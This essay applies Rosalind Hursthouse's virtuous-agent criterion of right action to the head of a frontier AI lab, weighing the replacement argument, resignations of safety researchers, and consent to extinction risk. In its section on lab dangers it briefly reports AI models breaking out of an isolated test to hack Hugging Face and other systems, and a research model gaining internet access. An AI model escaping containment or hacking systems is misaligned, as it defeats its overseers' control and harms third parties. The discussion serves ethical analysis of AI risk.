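# What a Virtuous Person Would Do at the Head of a Frontier AI Lab: Hursthouse's Criterion of Right Action and Its Limits

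## What does it mean to say that the right act is what a virtuous person would do?

Virtue ethics is one of the three main approaches in normative ethics, the study of how people should act and live. The other two are deontology, which starts from duties and rules, and consequentialism, which starts from the results of actions. Utilitarianism, the best-known kind of consequentialism, judges those results by happiness or well-being. Defenders of the three approaches often agree on what to do, but for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) gives the example of a person who obviously needs help. A utilitarian will say that helping produces the most well-being, a deontologist that it follows the Golden Rule, and a virtue ethicist that it is charitable. Virtue ethics goes back to Plato and Aristotle in the West and to Confucius and Mencius in the East.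 It declined in the nineteenth century and came back in the late 1950s, when Elizabeth Anscombe attacked the moral theories of the day in "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958).

Rosalind Hursthouse, a New Zealand philosopher who studied under Anscombe, gave revived virtue ethics its most influential account of right action. She holds that an act is right if and only if a virtuous person would characteristically do it in the circumstances, which this report calls the virtuous-agent criterion. Hursthouse developed it in her work on abortion and later turned to the treatment of animals. It should apply equally well to someone who runs a frontier AI lab, a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level yet reached, and who believes its product is dangerous. Whether it gives such a person definite guidance depends on what its terms mean, and several of them are harder to interpret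 than they first appear.

The following invented case expands one that Hursthouse sketches about telling someone a hurtful truth. Owen has spent six years on a novel. He gives the manuscript to Ruth, an old friend who edits fiction for a living, and asks what she thinks. Ruth thinks it is bad and that another draft would not fix it. Owen is about to quit his job to write the sequel.

### What it takes to have a virtue

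A virtue is a settled trait of character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with a habit such as drinking tea, because a virtue "goes all the way down" and shapes what a person notices, expects, values and feels as well as what she chooses and does. In *Virtue Theory and Abortion*, Hursthouse (1991) called this a "seamless disposition".

So honesty is more than not lying. Someone who does not lie because lies tend to come out has a sensible policy, but she would drop it if lies became less likely to be discovered. An honest person treats "that would be a lie" as a strong reason against saying something. She also prefers honest company and is not amused by stories of successful trickery. She does not have to share every truth that occurs to her. If Ruth sat next to a stranger on a train who was reading his own terrible novel, she could keep quiet and still be honest, but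 Owen has asked her.

A single act is poor evidence of a virtue, because a virtue involves so much. Even many frank remarks do not show that a speaker is honest unless we also know why she made them.

People have virtues to different degrees, and most decent people have blind spots. A man may be kind in nearly every situation and yet, out of snobbery, a little less kind to strangers with the wrong accent. A person of full virtue has no such gaps, and she has no contrary desires to fight down either. Suppose Ruth badly wants Owen to go on liking her, sees that she must not lie to him, and forces the truth out. Virtue ethicists, adapting Aristotle, call her "continent": she has the strength of will to do what she should. A fully virtuous person does it without the struggle. (She need not do it cheerfully. Sorrow at hurting a friend is a proper feeling, and it does not pull her toward lying.)

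This ranking can seem backwards, since we tend to admire people who find it hard to do right and do it anyway. Philippa Foot, another of Hursthouse's teachers, answered that whether they deserve extra credit depends on what makes it hard. A very poor woman who sees a stranger drop a full purse and hands it back deserves extra credit, because her circumstances make it hard. If she finds it hard only because she would like to keep other people's money, the difficulty comes from her character and she deserves no extra credit. Ruth's difficulty could be of either kind. She may be in mourning and hardly able to face any painful conversation this month, or she may just be unable to bear being disliked.

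Good intentions are not enough for virtue. We say that someone is honest "to a fault", or that compassion led her to tell a lie she should not have told, as if the virtues themselves lead people astray. Aristotle avoided this conclusion by distinguishing virtue proper from "natural virtue", the kindly or brave impulses that even a child can have. The child lacks practical wisdom (phronesis in Greek), the understanding, gained through experience, that lets a person see what matters in a situation and act well on it. A nice fifteen-year-old in Ruth's place might tell Owen that the book is wonderful. He would mean well, but he would help leave Owen without a job, because he thinks of benefiting Owen only in terms of how Owen feels this evening.

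A wise adult can foresee what an act is likely to do to the people involved, and virtue ethicists stress that she pays attention to this, since ignoring it would be reckless. She also recognises which features of a situation matter. Adolescents tend to weigh the disadvantage to themselves against the honesty or kindness of an act, whereas a wise Ruth hardly notices the awkwardness of the conversation. A wise person may still get things wrong through ignorance, but only where the ignorance is not her fault. An adult who does harm because she was thoughtless or short-sighted, or because she assumed that what suits her suits everyone, has no such excuse.

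### From the premises to the criterion

In the 1991 paper, Hursthouse compared her theory with outlines of its two rivals to show how similar their structures are. Each theory starts with a premise that links right action to another concept and must then explain that concept.

| Theory | An action is right if and only if… | What fills this in |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | it accords with a moral rule or principle | A moral rule is one that God lays on us, or that reason requires, or that all rational beings would choose |
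| Act-utilitarianism | it promotes the best consequences | The best consequences are those that maximise happiness |
| Virtue ethics | a virtuous agent would do it in the circumstances | A virtuous agent has and exercises the virtues; a virtue is a character trait that a human being needs to flourish or live well |

Hursthouse calls the opening premises "purely formal". Someone told only to act as a virtuous agent would act learns as little as someone told to follow the moral rules, whatever those may be. The content comes from the right-hand column.

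Hursthouse spells out the seemingly trivial point that a virtuous agent is someone who has the virtues because critics kept assuming that such an agent must be someone disposed to follow a deontologist's rules. If they were right, her theory would just be deontology with a virtuous agent added. The point also helps her answer the charge of circularity. Her account would be circular if it defined "right" as "what the virtuous do" and "virtuous" as "inclined to do what is right". Instead, she explains right action through the virtuous agent, the agent through the virtues, and the virtues through what people need in order to flourish. In a footnote, she leaves open whether the account of flourishing itself relies on the idea of right action, which would create a larger circle.

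"Flourishing" is an imperfect translation of *eudaimonia*, because plants can flourish but only rational beings can have eudaimonia. The usual alternative is "happiness", but each of us is normally the authority on whether we are happy, whereas a person can be mistaken about whether she is flourishing, just as she can be mistaken about her health. Most virtue ethicists count acting virtuously as part of flourishing, rather than treating flourishing as a later reward for virtue, so they think a life devoted to getting rich is wasted even if the person enjoys it. The Stoics thought virtue was enough for flourishing, while Aristotle thought a person also needs some external goods, which depend on luck. Hursthouse admits that the concept is difficult, but replies that deontologists and utilitarians have similar difficulties with "rationality" and "happiness". That seems a fair reply, though it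 doesn't resolve the difficulty for any of them.

Hursthouse does not try to define every moral word by reference to the virtuous agent. Charity, for example, is concerned with the good of others, so a person with false ideas about what is good for others will lack it, however warm her feelings. Ruth therefore has to know whether it would be bad for Owen to lose his salary to a second unpublishable book. Hursthouse also insists that any flourishing life calls for the same set of traits. In her view, wives and mothers need courage just as soldiers do, and judges need kindness to live well. By the same reasoning, chief executives need the same traits as everyone else.

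Her book *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) keeps the opening premise but adds the word "characteristically": a right action is "what a virtuous agent would, characteristically, do in the circumstances". Kawall (2014), in *Qualified Agent and Agent-Based Virtue Ethics and the Problems of Right Action*, explains that the word excludes occasions when a virtuous person acts out of character, for example because she is exhausted or drugged. If Ruth gushes over the manuscript after two nights without sleep, that isn't right just because she is usually honest.

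Later in the book Hursthouse makes an exception for tragic dilemmas, choices from which even a virtuous person cannot emerge with her life unmarred. In these, she writes, "a decision is right iff it is what such an agent would decide" ("iff" means "if and only if"). The action itself, she adds, "may be too terrible to be called 'right' or 'good'".

### Rules made of virtue words

The criterion seems least useful to the people who most need it. If Ruth were wise, she would already know what to do, but if she isn't, it is unclear how she could work out what a wise person would do. Robert Louden raised this objection in 1984, adding that even if a moral exemplar explained himself, he might not say anything others could use.

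Hursthouse answers that we can often ask someone better than ourselves. Her main answer, though, is that we don't have to picture an exemplar, because every virtue yields an instruction, such as "do what is honest", and every vice a prohibition, such as "do not do what is cruel". She calls these the v-rules. In their encyclopedia entry, she and Glen Pettigrove make fun of the idea that a student torn between music and engineering should ask herself what Socrates would have studied. Instead of imagining what Socrates would do, Ruth can ask whether praising the book would be dishonest, whether dodging Owen's calls would be cowardly, and whether sending the verdict by text message would be cruel.

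Much of the guidance comes from the vices, because there are so many words for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists more than thirty, including "irresponsible", "short-sighted", "presumptuous", "hypocritical" and "pusillanimous". The rule "Be honest" leaves Ruth with many things she might say to Owen, but she can rule out a good number of them as tactless and several more as feeble.

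Hursthouse (2006), in *Applying Virtue Ethics to Our Treatment of the Other Animals*, describes the whole method as "thinking about what to do using the virtue and vice terms". Her simplest example is a person who refrains from pulling a cat's tail because it would be cruel. Such terms have conditions for correct use, so they do more than express disapproval. Hursthouse argues that an act is cruel if it inflicts pain for a purpose that does not justify it, even if the agent regrets it. She is replying to philosophers who say that the agent must enjoy the victim's suffering or not care about it. On her account, Ruth is cruel if she goes through the novel's faults to win an old argument, however sorry she says she is, but probably not if she does it because Owen is about to resign.

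Ruth also cannot settle the matter by pointing to her rights. In the abortion paper, Hursthouse argued that a person can exercise a moral right and still act selfishly, callously or disloyally in doing so. Ruth has every right to keep her opinion of the book to herself, but exercising that right might still be cowardly.

The v-rules may conflict, as when honesty seems to call for the truth and kindness for a lie. Hursthouse pointed out that deontologists have the same problem with their rules, and that some of the conflicts are only apparent. In her example, a person hesitates to tell a hurtful truth because she thinks a lie would be kind. Hursthouse suggested that this person may need to realise that one does people no kindness by hiding this particular sort of truth from them. If that is true in Owen's case, Ruth had misapplied the word "kind" and never had to decide whether kindness outranks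 honesty. This reply works only when the conflict is apparent, and nothing in Hursthouse's argument guarantees that every conflict is.

One can feel a little cheated here, since all the difficulty now lies in applying the words. Hursthouse agreed that her rules are hard to apply but denied that this is a fault. She argued that calling it one assumes a moral theory should supply directions that "any reasonably clever adolescent" could follow, which she thought quite implausible. There are youthful mathematical geniuses but hardly any youthful moral ones, which suggests, as Aristotle had noticed, that moral knowledge takes experience of life. She gave a similar answer to critics who objected that virtue ethicists rely on their own views about what is worthwhile. A woman deciding whether to tell her father that he has cancer would not take advice from someone who professed no views about what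 matters in life.

I think it is enough to tell people who want a decision procedure that many deontologists and utilitarians have also given up hope of rules that anyone could apply without judgment. This reply helps less when two experienced people disagree about whether an act is cowardly. Hursthouse expected such disagreements, on the plausible ground that some people are wiser than others. Kawall adds that ordinary adults have had some moral training and have some virtues in part, so their own reactions are a rough guide to what a better person would do.

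### Guidance, assessment and two senses of "right"

Before she speaks to Owen, Ruth wants to know what she should do. A friend who hears about it afterwards may want to know whether she acted well. Philosophers call an answer to Ruth's question action guidance and an answer to the friend's question action assessment. In *Does virtue ethics allow us to make better judgments of the actions of others?*, Van Zyl borrows a finer division from William Frankena, who wanted a moral theory to help people decide what to do, advise others, judge their own conduct and judge other people's.

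Guidance and assessment usually go together. If Ruth should tell Owen the truth gently, then she acts well when she does so. They differ when something has already gone wrong. Suppose that three years ago Ruth read the opening chapters and, to avoid a scene, told Owen they were brilliant, and that he kept going because of that. She ought to own up now. But an honest person would not have been in this position, and owning up is nothing for Ruth to be proud of, since it is only the least bad way out of a mess she made. Harman (2014), in *Rosalind Hursthouse's "On Virtue Ethics"*, a review of the 1999 book, discusses a choice of this kind, in which one option may be right in the action-guiding sense even though nothing the person can do is "all right".

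Van Zyl (2011), in *What About Ought?*, follows the philosopher Daniel Russell in distinguishing guidance, which helps people decide what to do, from assessment, which concerns what it is reasonable to approve or disapprove of. Van Zyl (2010), in *Right action and the non-virtuous agent*, argues that the criterion is adequate for assessing actions but that we should turn to the v-rules for guidance. Ruth would then not need to ask what a virtuous person would do in her place, where no virtuous person would be. She would ask whether it is dishonest to stay silent any longer. The proposal is attractive, but it may give the criterion a smaller role than Hursthouse intended, since she presented her theory from the start as an answer to "What should I do?"

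The word "right" is similarly ambiguous. Most modern moral philosophers use it for acts that are permissible or required, so any act that is not right is wrong. Hursthouse sometimes does the same, as when she writes that "both the obligatory and the supererogatory are right" (a supererogatory act goes beyond duty). More often, Kawall observes, she reserves it for an act that "merits praise rather than blame" and that the agent can take pride in. In this sense, an act can fail to be right without being wrong.

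Suppose Ruth sends Owen a short, accurate, civil email about the novel and goes to lunch. She has told no lie and has probably done nothing impermissible. But she falls far short of the standard Hursthouse sets in a passage van Zyl quotes, where the virtuous agent tells the truth "after much painful thought, for the right reasons, feeling deep regret", and has arranged what support she can for the person who hears it.

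Kawall (2021), in *Virtue Ethics, Narrative, and Revisionary Accounts of Rightness*, objects that anyone who calls this higher standard "right" is no longer talking about rightness. Praiseworthiness comes in degrees, while an act is either permissible or not. The platitude that one should always do the right thing would also be false if "right" meant "excellent", because a flawed person sometimes should not attempt the excellent thing. Hursthouse herself was uneasy about the word, and wrote in 1999 that virtue ethicists talk of "right action" only under pressure, to keep up a conversation with other moral philosophers, and would rather talk of acting well.

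Neither sense of "right" fits the criterion in every case. In one of Kawall's examples, virtuous people characteristically pay the correct bus fare, but it would be odd to call that excellent. If "right" means "permissible" instead, Ruth's confession about the opening chapters is a problem. No virtuous person would be in her position, so the criterion cannot count the confession as right, and it would follow that she may not confess. The encyclopedia entry suggests that a virtue ethicist can accept this, because "right action" can mean the best act available, a commendable act, or merely one that deserves no blame. A virtue ethicist can define one of these through the virtues and use other concepts for the rest.

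Someone who calls an act right may mean that it is permissible or that it is admirable. A person who defends her decision to run a frontier lab may have shown only that the work is permissible, and she would need a different and much harder argument to show that it is admirable.

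## What does the head of a frontier lab have to decide?

The head of a frontier lab has to decide whether to go ahead each time her company is about to train a more capable model. In training, a model acquires its abilities from enormous amounts of data and computation. Labs pay for this with investors' money and by selling access to their existing models. The leading labs include Google, Anthropic (run by Dario Amodei) and OpenAI (run by Sam Altman). Each has to keep improving its models to stay at the frontier, because the others keep releasing better ones. The head usually has the largest say in what her company trains, when it stops, what it promises the public and which laws it supports.

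### What people at the labs believe about the danger

Amodei and Altman both say publicly that AI could end in disaster. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Amodei told the UN Security Council on September 23, 2026 that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman warned the council that "we could lose control of the future to AI."

Evan Hubinger leads work at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Two weeks earlier, he had written in a post that he personally estimated a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human) and was not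 clearly on track to find one.

Hubinger is worried about later systems that might improve themselves, and he considers the risk from current models low, as Maxwell (2026) points out in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*. In its August 2026 safety report, Anthropic similarly rated as low the risk that highly capable AI could do research and development on its own with catastrophic results, but it was less confident of this than before. So someone can think that a lab's current product is fairly safe and that its overall project is extremely dangerous. On that view, most of the danger lies in models that the lab head has not yet trained and can still choose not to train.

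Nobody can check a figure like Hubinger's against a track record, but it is not eccentric. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) describes a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. The typical answer rose to 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. He also thinks researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

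The worry became more concrete in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of an isolated test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged hacks by their own systems.

Suppose that a lab head believes roughly what Hubinger does. She thinks there is at least a one in ten chance that the technology her company is helping to build will kill everyone, and that nobody yet knows how to prevent it. She expects her rivals to keep going no matter what she does. She also believes that AI could cure diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty, so stopping would have a downside too.

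### Four options

One option is to withdraw from frontier work. The company would stop training more capable models and do something else, such as campaigning or safety research that it publishes. None of the leading labs has done this, and the nearest examples are individual employees who resigned.

She could instead train more capable models about as fast as her rivals do. She could still spend heavily on safety and wish that everyone would slow down. ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) noted that both Altman and Amodei had called for a slower pace while continuing to advance their own technology. OpenAI told reporters in September that on August 28 it had started training a new model significantly more powerful than Astra, the best it had released.

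A lab can also limit itself alone, by slowing down, pausing or holding back a model while its rivals carry on. It may promise in advance to do this under certain conditions, or do it without a promise when something goes wrong. Anthropic made such promises until February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers of a November statement against the company cite that decision. But by early September, according to Nolan, Anthropic and OpenAI had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated what their models had done in tests of hacking ability.

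OpenAI then went further, halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Altman's appearance at the Security Council fell during the halt. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI explains that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An eleven-day pause probably does little to weaken a lab's position, but a year-long pause might leave it behind the frontier, and its self-restraint would then be hard to distinguish from withdrawal.

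Finally, the lab head could seek binding limits on everyone, through laws, treaties or enforceable agreements between companies. She can combine this with any of the other three options, since a company can lobby for a treaty whether or not it is still in the race. At the Security Council, Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control did not justify constraining AI with new global governance.

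Staff have also pressed for limits. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. But competition law may treat an agreement between companies to slow down as collusion, and Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says that companies restraining themselves together would currently risk antitrust liability.

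### The replacement argument

People who fear this technology but build it anyway usually defend doing so with the replacement argument: if a careful lab left the frontier, less careful ones would take its place.

Anthropic gives its version in a long document about the character and values it wants its AI model, Claude, to have. There Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, admit that the company is in a "peculiar position", since it is developing a technology that it thinks may be among the most dangerous in history. They call this "a calculated bet" and deny that it is a contradiction. Their reasoning takes only a few sentences, but it needs five premises:

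- Powerful AI is coming whether or not this lab builds it.
- The outcome is likely to be better if developers who focus on safety are at the frontier.
- This lab focuses on safety more than the developers who would otherwise have its place.
- To do any good there, the lab must succeed commercially, because sales allow it to do research on frontier models and give it influence over policy and industry norms.
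- The good it does by staying is greater than the harm it does by adding another competitor to the race.

If all of these premises are true, a careful lab should stay. Askell and colleagues introduce the first premise with an "if" and do not defend it in that passage. They also leave the last premise unstated there, but the argument fails without it, because even the most careful lab could do more harm than good by making the others hurry.

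Later in the document they concede that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI quite differently, with more caution and less commercial pressure. They describe Anthropic's strategy as a bet that taking part in AI development is better than abstaining. They say that the environment is far from ideal, but that the company takes full responsibility for its actions regardless. They also accept that many good, wise and reasonable people disagree with the strategy.

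Marks describes the same situation less favourably. He thinks companies keep building because they fear less responsible competitors and face commercial pressure. In the constitution, commercial success is a means to safety, but Marks lists commercial pressure as a separate cause, which could keep a lab building even if the replacement argument were wrong.

### Why Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

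Joe Carlsmith has accepted a version of this argument, but with more reservations than most people who accept it. He is a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, much of it studying the risks of advanced AI. In November 2025 he left to help design Claude's character, and he became one of the constitution's two lead authors. He explained the move in a long essay.

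His main reason was that working at Anthropic might be the best way for him to help. Shaping the character of an AI system that may come to surpass people is an unprecedented problem, and he thought his background suited it. After years of writing about AI companies from a distance, he also wanted to see how one worked from the inside. He was not confident he had chosen correctly.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like to be. Frontier companies are well placed to do useful things such as setting an example in testing for danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting appropriate regulation. He considers Anthropic unusually likely to do them, and thinks this outweighs its part in speeding up the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

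But his own decision did not depend on this. He knows safety researchers at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful, and he still thinks they are right to work there, because their particular work does good. A lab head cannot easily use this defence, because the head decides whether the whole project continues.

Carlsmith considered several objections to his choice:

- **Talent:** Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety. He took this seriously and joined anyway.
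- **Independence:** An employee may lose the freedom to speak, or gradually come to think like his colleagues. He arranged to write freely about most subjects, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself, and said that he would see a failure of this arrangement as a strong reason to leave.
- **Money:** A salary and shares could bias him. He planned to live in a way that would let him walk away, but recognised that some of the risk would remain.
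- **Endorsement:** People might take his joining as approval of everything the company does. He replied by listing disagreements. For instance, he thought it plausible that he would push harder than Anthropic for some forms of AI regulation.

He put the probability that this technology destroys the future of the human species in the double digits, and thought there was a serious chance that Anthropic would cause the catastrophe or play an important part in it. He thought no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He also didn't think anyone had an adequate plan. The best one he could describe was to get lucky, or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem in time, even though people might not be able to trust those systems or check their work.

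Carlsmith concludes that the benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the risk of building it. He thinks the only viable justification is the replacement argument, that someone else may build it anyway. In principle, he sees a clear solution. Everyone would hold back until people understand far better how to proceed safely, and he wants Anthropic to support the right efforts to bring this about. He does not infer that Anthropic should shut down by itself today, but he thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race alone, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

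Carlsmith ends the essay hoping that the stakes are lower than he fears. If they are not, he writes, people are moving "far too fast, with far too little grip on what we are doing."

### The case for leaving

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, has similar fears but draws a different conclusion. On October 8, 2026, he addressed an open letter to researchers at the frontier labs, titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026).

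He first admits that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning, and he changed course only after ChatGPT appeared. He does not condemn those who stay at the companies, and grants that they have real reasons to, including access to information and resources the public lacks. But he believes safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

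Bengio also rejects the replacement argument. He observes that Americans say China must not get there first, and that each American company says the same of the others, claiming that it alone would deploy the technology morally. He replies that neither country and none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely. If he is right, it matters less who wins, because any winner would be building something it could not control. He has an interest in the outcome, since he wants people to join efforts like LawZero, the non-profit he founded to develop AI that is safe by design.

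Some staff had already left, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned on September 8 after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his statement, in which he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not deeply absorbed what is at stake. He thought people at Anthropic have, but that they believe nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore get there first. Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble" and argued that anyone who tries to solve alignment in a hurry should first be extraordinarily confident that no better course is available. Stanciuc stresses that Coxon described the companies' safety work as inadequate to the pressure on it, not as fake.

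Coxon's departure prompted Joe Benton to explain why he had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier. He reports that many of his former colleagues feel trapped. They fear that if their company stops, less conscientious people will take its place, and that if it continues, they may take part in enormous harm. Benton responded by joining METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. He doubts that governments will find the will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier.

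These appeals concern employees. For the person in charge, "leaving" can mean resigning and letting the company carry on under someone else, or trying to take the whole company out of the race. If she resigns, the replacement argument applies to her, since her successor may be less careful. If she tries to withdraw the company, the owners or the board may replace her first.

### Which facts are in dispute

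Carlsmith, Bengio, Coxon and Benton all think that the danger is grave and that the labs are moving too fast. They have made different choices partly because they see the facts differently, and some outsiders reject even what these four agree on.

Some commentators doubt that the danger is real and suspect that the labs warn of it to advertise how powerful their products are, or to win rules that would shut out smaller competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that many of the labs' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere and widespread, but weaker evidence that the researchers' estimates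 are right, because they can share a mistake.

Whether powerful AI is coming regardless depends largely on whether rivals can coordinate. Benton insists that people are choosing to build this technology and could choose to build it differently. Coxon thought that the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American labs more feasible, though he did not think the world was on track to prevent a global race. Bengio does not expect sufficient regulation in time. The evidence from September 2026 is mixed. The American government rejected global controls at the UN but began a dialogue on AI with China. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, that Anthropic and OpenAI had nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. This could suggest either that rivals can cooperate or that they fail to even when they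 come close.

People also disagree about whether any lab is much more careful than its rivals. Carlsmith felt better about Anthropic's attitude to safety than about some competitors'. Benton, who worked at Anthropic, thinks the company has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. The record on outside testing does not clearly favour Anthropic either. Maxwell notes that Anthropic had not shared Claude Mythos 5.1, then its latest model, with Britain's AI Security Institute, which had recently tested OpenAI's most powerful model before release.

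The hardest premise to check is that a careful lab does more good than harm by staying, because nobody can observe the same decade without Anthropic in it. Carlsmith's judgement that the industry would be worse without the company is an educated guess, as he more or less admits, and so is the opposite judgement. The company's commercial success is no longer in doubt. It raised more than $81 billion when it went public on November 19, 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). That money could pay for a great deal of safety research as well as the next, more dangerous model.

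## What do the virtues require of the lab head, and what do they rule out?

A lab head has to decide whether to train the next model long before anyone can settle these disputes. Hursthouse dealt with a similar difficulty when she wrote about abortion. Philosophers had argued for years about whether a fetus has a right to life, but a pregnant woman cannot wait for them to agree.

### Hursthouse's method

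In the second half of her 1991 paper, Hursthouse sets aside the status of the fetus and starts from facts nearly everybody knows. Pregnancy lasts about nine months and usually ends with a baby, and parents tend to care passionately about their children. She asks how these facts figure in the "practical reasoning, actions and passions, thoughts and reactions" of people who have the virtues and people who lack them.

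Hursthouse's question distinguishes between abortions even when they involve the same operation at the same stage of pregnancy. One woman already has several children and fears that another would leave her unable to be a good mother to them. A second woman avoids parenthood only to have a good time. Hursthouse faults only the second woman, for her poor grasp of what is worthwhile in life. Hursthouse judges thoughts as well as acts, and writes that when someone grieves over a miscarriage, it is callous to say "What a fuss about nothing!" or even to think it.

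Hard circumstances can change the verdict. Hursthouse mentions nineteenth-century women whose job was to crawl along tunnels hauling coal. If such a woman saw pregnancy only as months of misery, her reaction showed that something was "terribly amiss" in the conditions of her life, not that she was shallow.

The head of a frontier lab can also see that many of the people who build these systems are afraid of them, and that nobody has a reliable way to control an AI much cleverer than its makers. The technology could save people who are now dying, but it could also cause a disaster that kills people who have never used it. Suppose that two lab heads order identical training runs. The first has gone through her critics' arguments, has given outsiders the power to stop the run, and would be relieved if a treaty forbade it. The second thinks of the danger as a problem for the communications team.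 Only the first could be acting well, even though their companies are doing the same thing.

The parallel with abortion is imperfect because a lab head cannot treat the probability of catastrophe as irrelevant, the way Hursthouse can treat the status of the fetus. A good person might accept a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe and refuse a one-in-ten chance. Estimating this risk sensibly also takes technical knowledge that ordinary experience of life does not supply, though Hursthouse may be right that moral wisdom is not "recondite" and does not depend on the discoveries of academic philosophers. A wise lab head therefore has to know which experts to ask and when to distrust their answers.

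No published work appears to apply Hursthouse's criterion to someone in this position, so the verdicts that follow extend her method beyond anything she wrote. The nearest precedent is *Virtue Ethics and Postponing Human Extinction* (2025) by Bryan, a physician, who argues that the character of the people "at the helm" matters when they deliberate about climate change, nuclear war or rogue AI. He wants virtue ethics to supplement other theories, and he cites Hursthouse for the view that it gives no guidance in hard cases, but in the 1991 paper she treats that view as an objection to answer.

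*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) is about developers rather than lab heads. It recommends that they be honest about what their models can do, humble about what they don't know, and alert to new risks. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) is about the character of the AI itself. In its experiments, models trained on virtue-ethical principles did well on ordinary safety tests but increasingly endorsed behaviour that would endanger humanity in a far more capable system. So a virtuous lab head could not make her product safe simply by giving it a character like hers.

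### Justice and the people nobody asked

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares Sam Altman deciding whether to release a new model with a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it could also do far more harm, and nobody knows the probability of that harm. The driver also asks his passengers first, whereas Altman does not ask the people his decision would put at risk.

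Athanassoulis and Ross (2010), in *A Virtue Ethical Account of Making Decisions about Risk*, explain why asking matters. They distinguish the person who decides to take a risk, the person who may be harmed, and the person who may benefit. They are most troubled when the decider stands to benefit and somebody else may suffer. Their clearest example is a man who plays Russian roulette on an unknowing victim for his own excitement. They contrast him with a careful lorry driver who kills a child who runs into the road. Both exposed someone to a risk of death, but the driver had a good reason to be on the road, and everyone shares the benefits and dangers of traffic.

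A lab head falls somewhere between the two. She would die in the catastrophe too, and if AI cures diseases, strangers will benefit. But nobody can opt out of the risk, and her shareholders stand to gain much more than most of the people at risk. Athanassoulis and Ross add that some outcomes ought "never (or almost never) to be risked", even at low probability. Their example is accidents at nuclear power stations, and human extinction is surely a stronger candidate.

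This suggests a simple argument that justice forbids frontier work altogether. A just person does not expose others to a serious risk of death without their agreement, however much good she hopes to achieve. Frontier work exposes everyone to such a risk, and hardly anyone has agreed to it.

The first premise is too strong if it means that each person must agree. Häggström accepts that this would let anyone veto any large project. Even Steigleder, who defends a right not to be exposed to risks of harm in *Risk and Rights* (2012), thinks we must also consider the rights of those who impose such risks. Häggström asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. Bryan doubts that voters would look beyond their own interests, and prefers a world authority. Neither view allows the head of a company to consent on everyone's behalf.

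In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) offers another reply. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and likens humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, when refusing it is dangerous too. This is a good point about the patient's interests, but it does not answer the complaint about consent, because a surgeon who thinks an operation is in your interest still has to ask you first.

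A better reply uses the replacement argument. Justice forbids adding to the danger that people face without their agreement, and a careful lab head may be reducing that danger. Suppose several men are taking turns to play Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger, with one bullet in six chambers. A woman who cannot stop them takes one man's turn, using a revolver with one bullet in ten chambers. She points a loaded gun at the stranger, but she lowers his risk from that turn from about 17% to 10%.

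Some people will say that a just person would never touch the gun. That view is hard to prove wrong, but it is demanding, because it tells the woman to leave the stranger in greater danger. If we reject it, justice alone does not forbid all frontier work. It still sets the severe condition that she must replace one of the men, because taking an extra turn would make things worse, even with her better revolver. We would also expect her to shout for help the whole time and to put the gun down as soon as help came.

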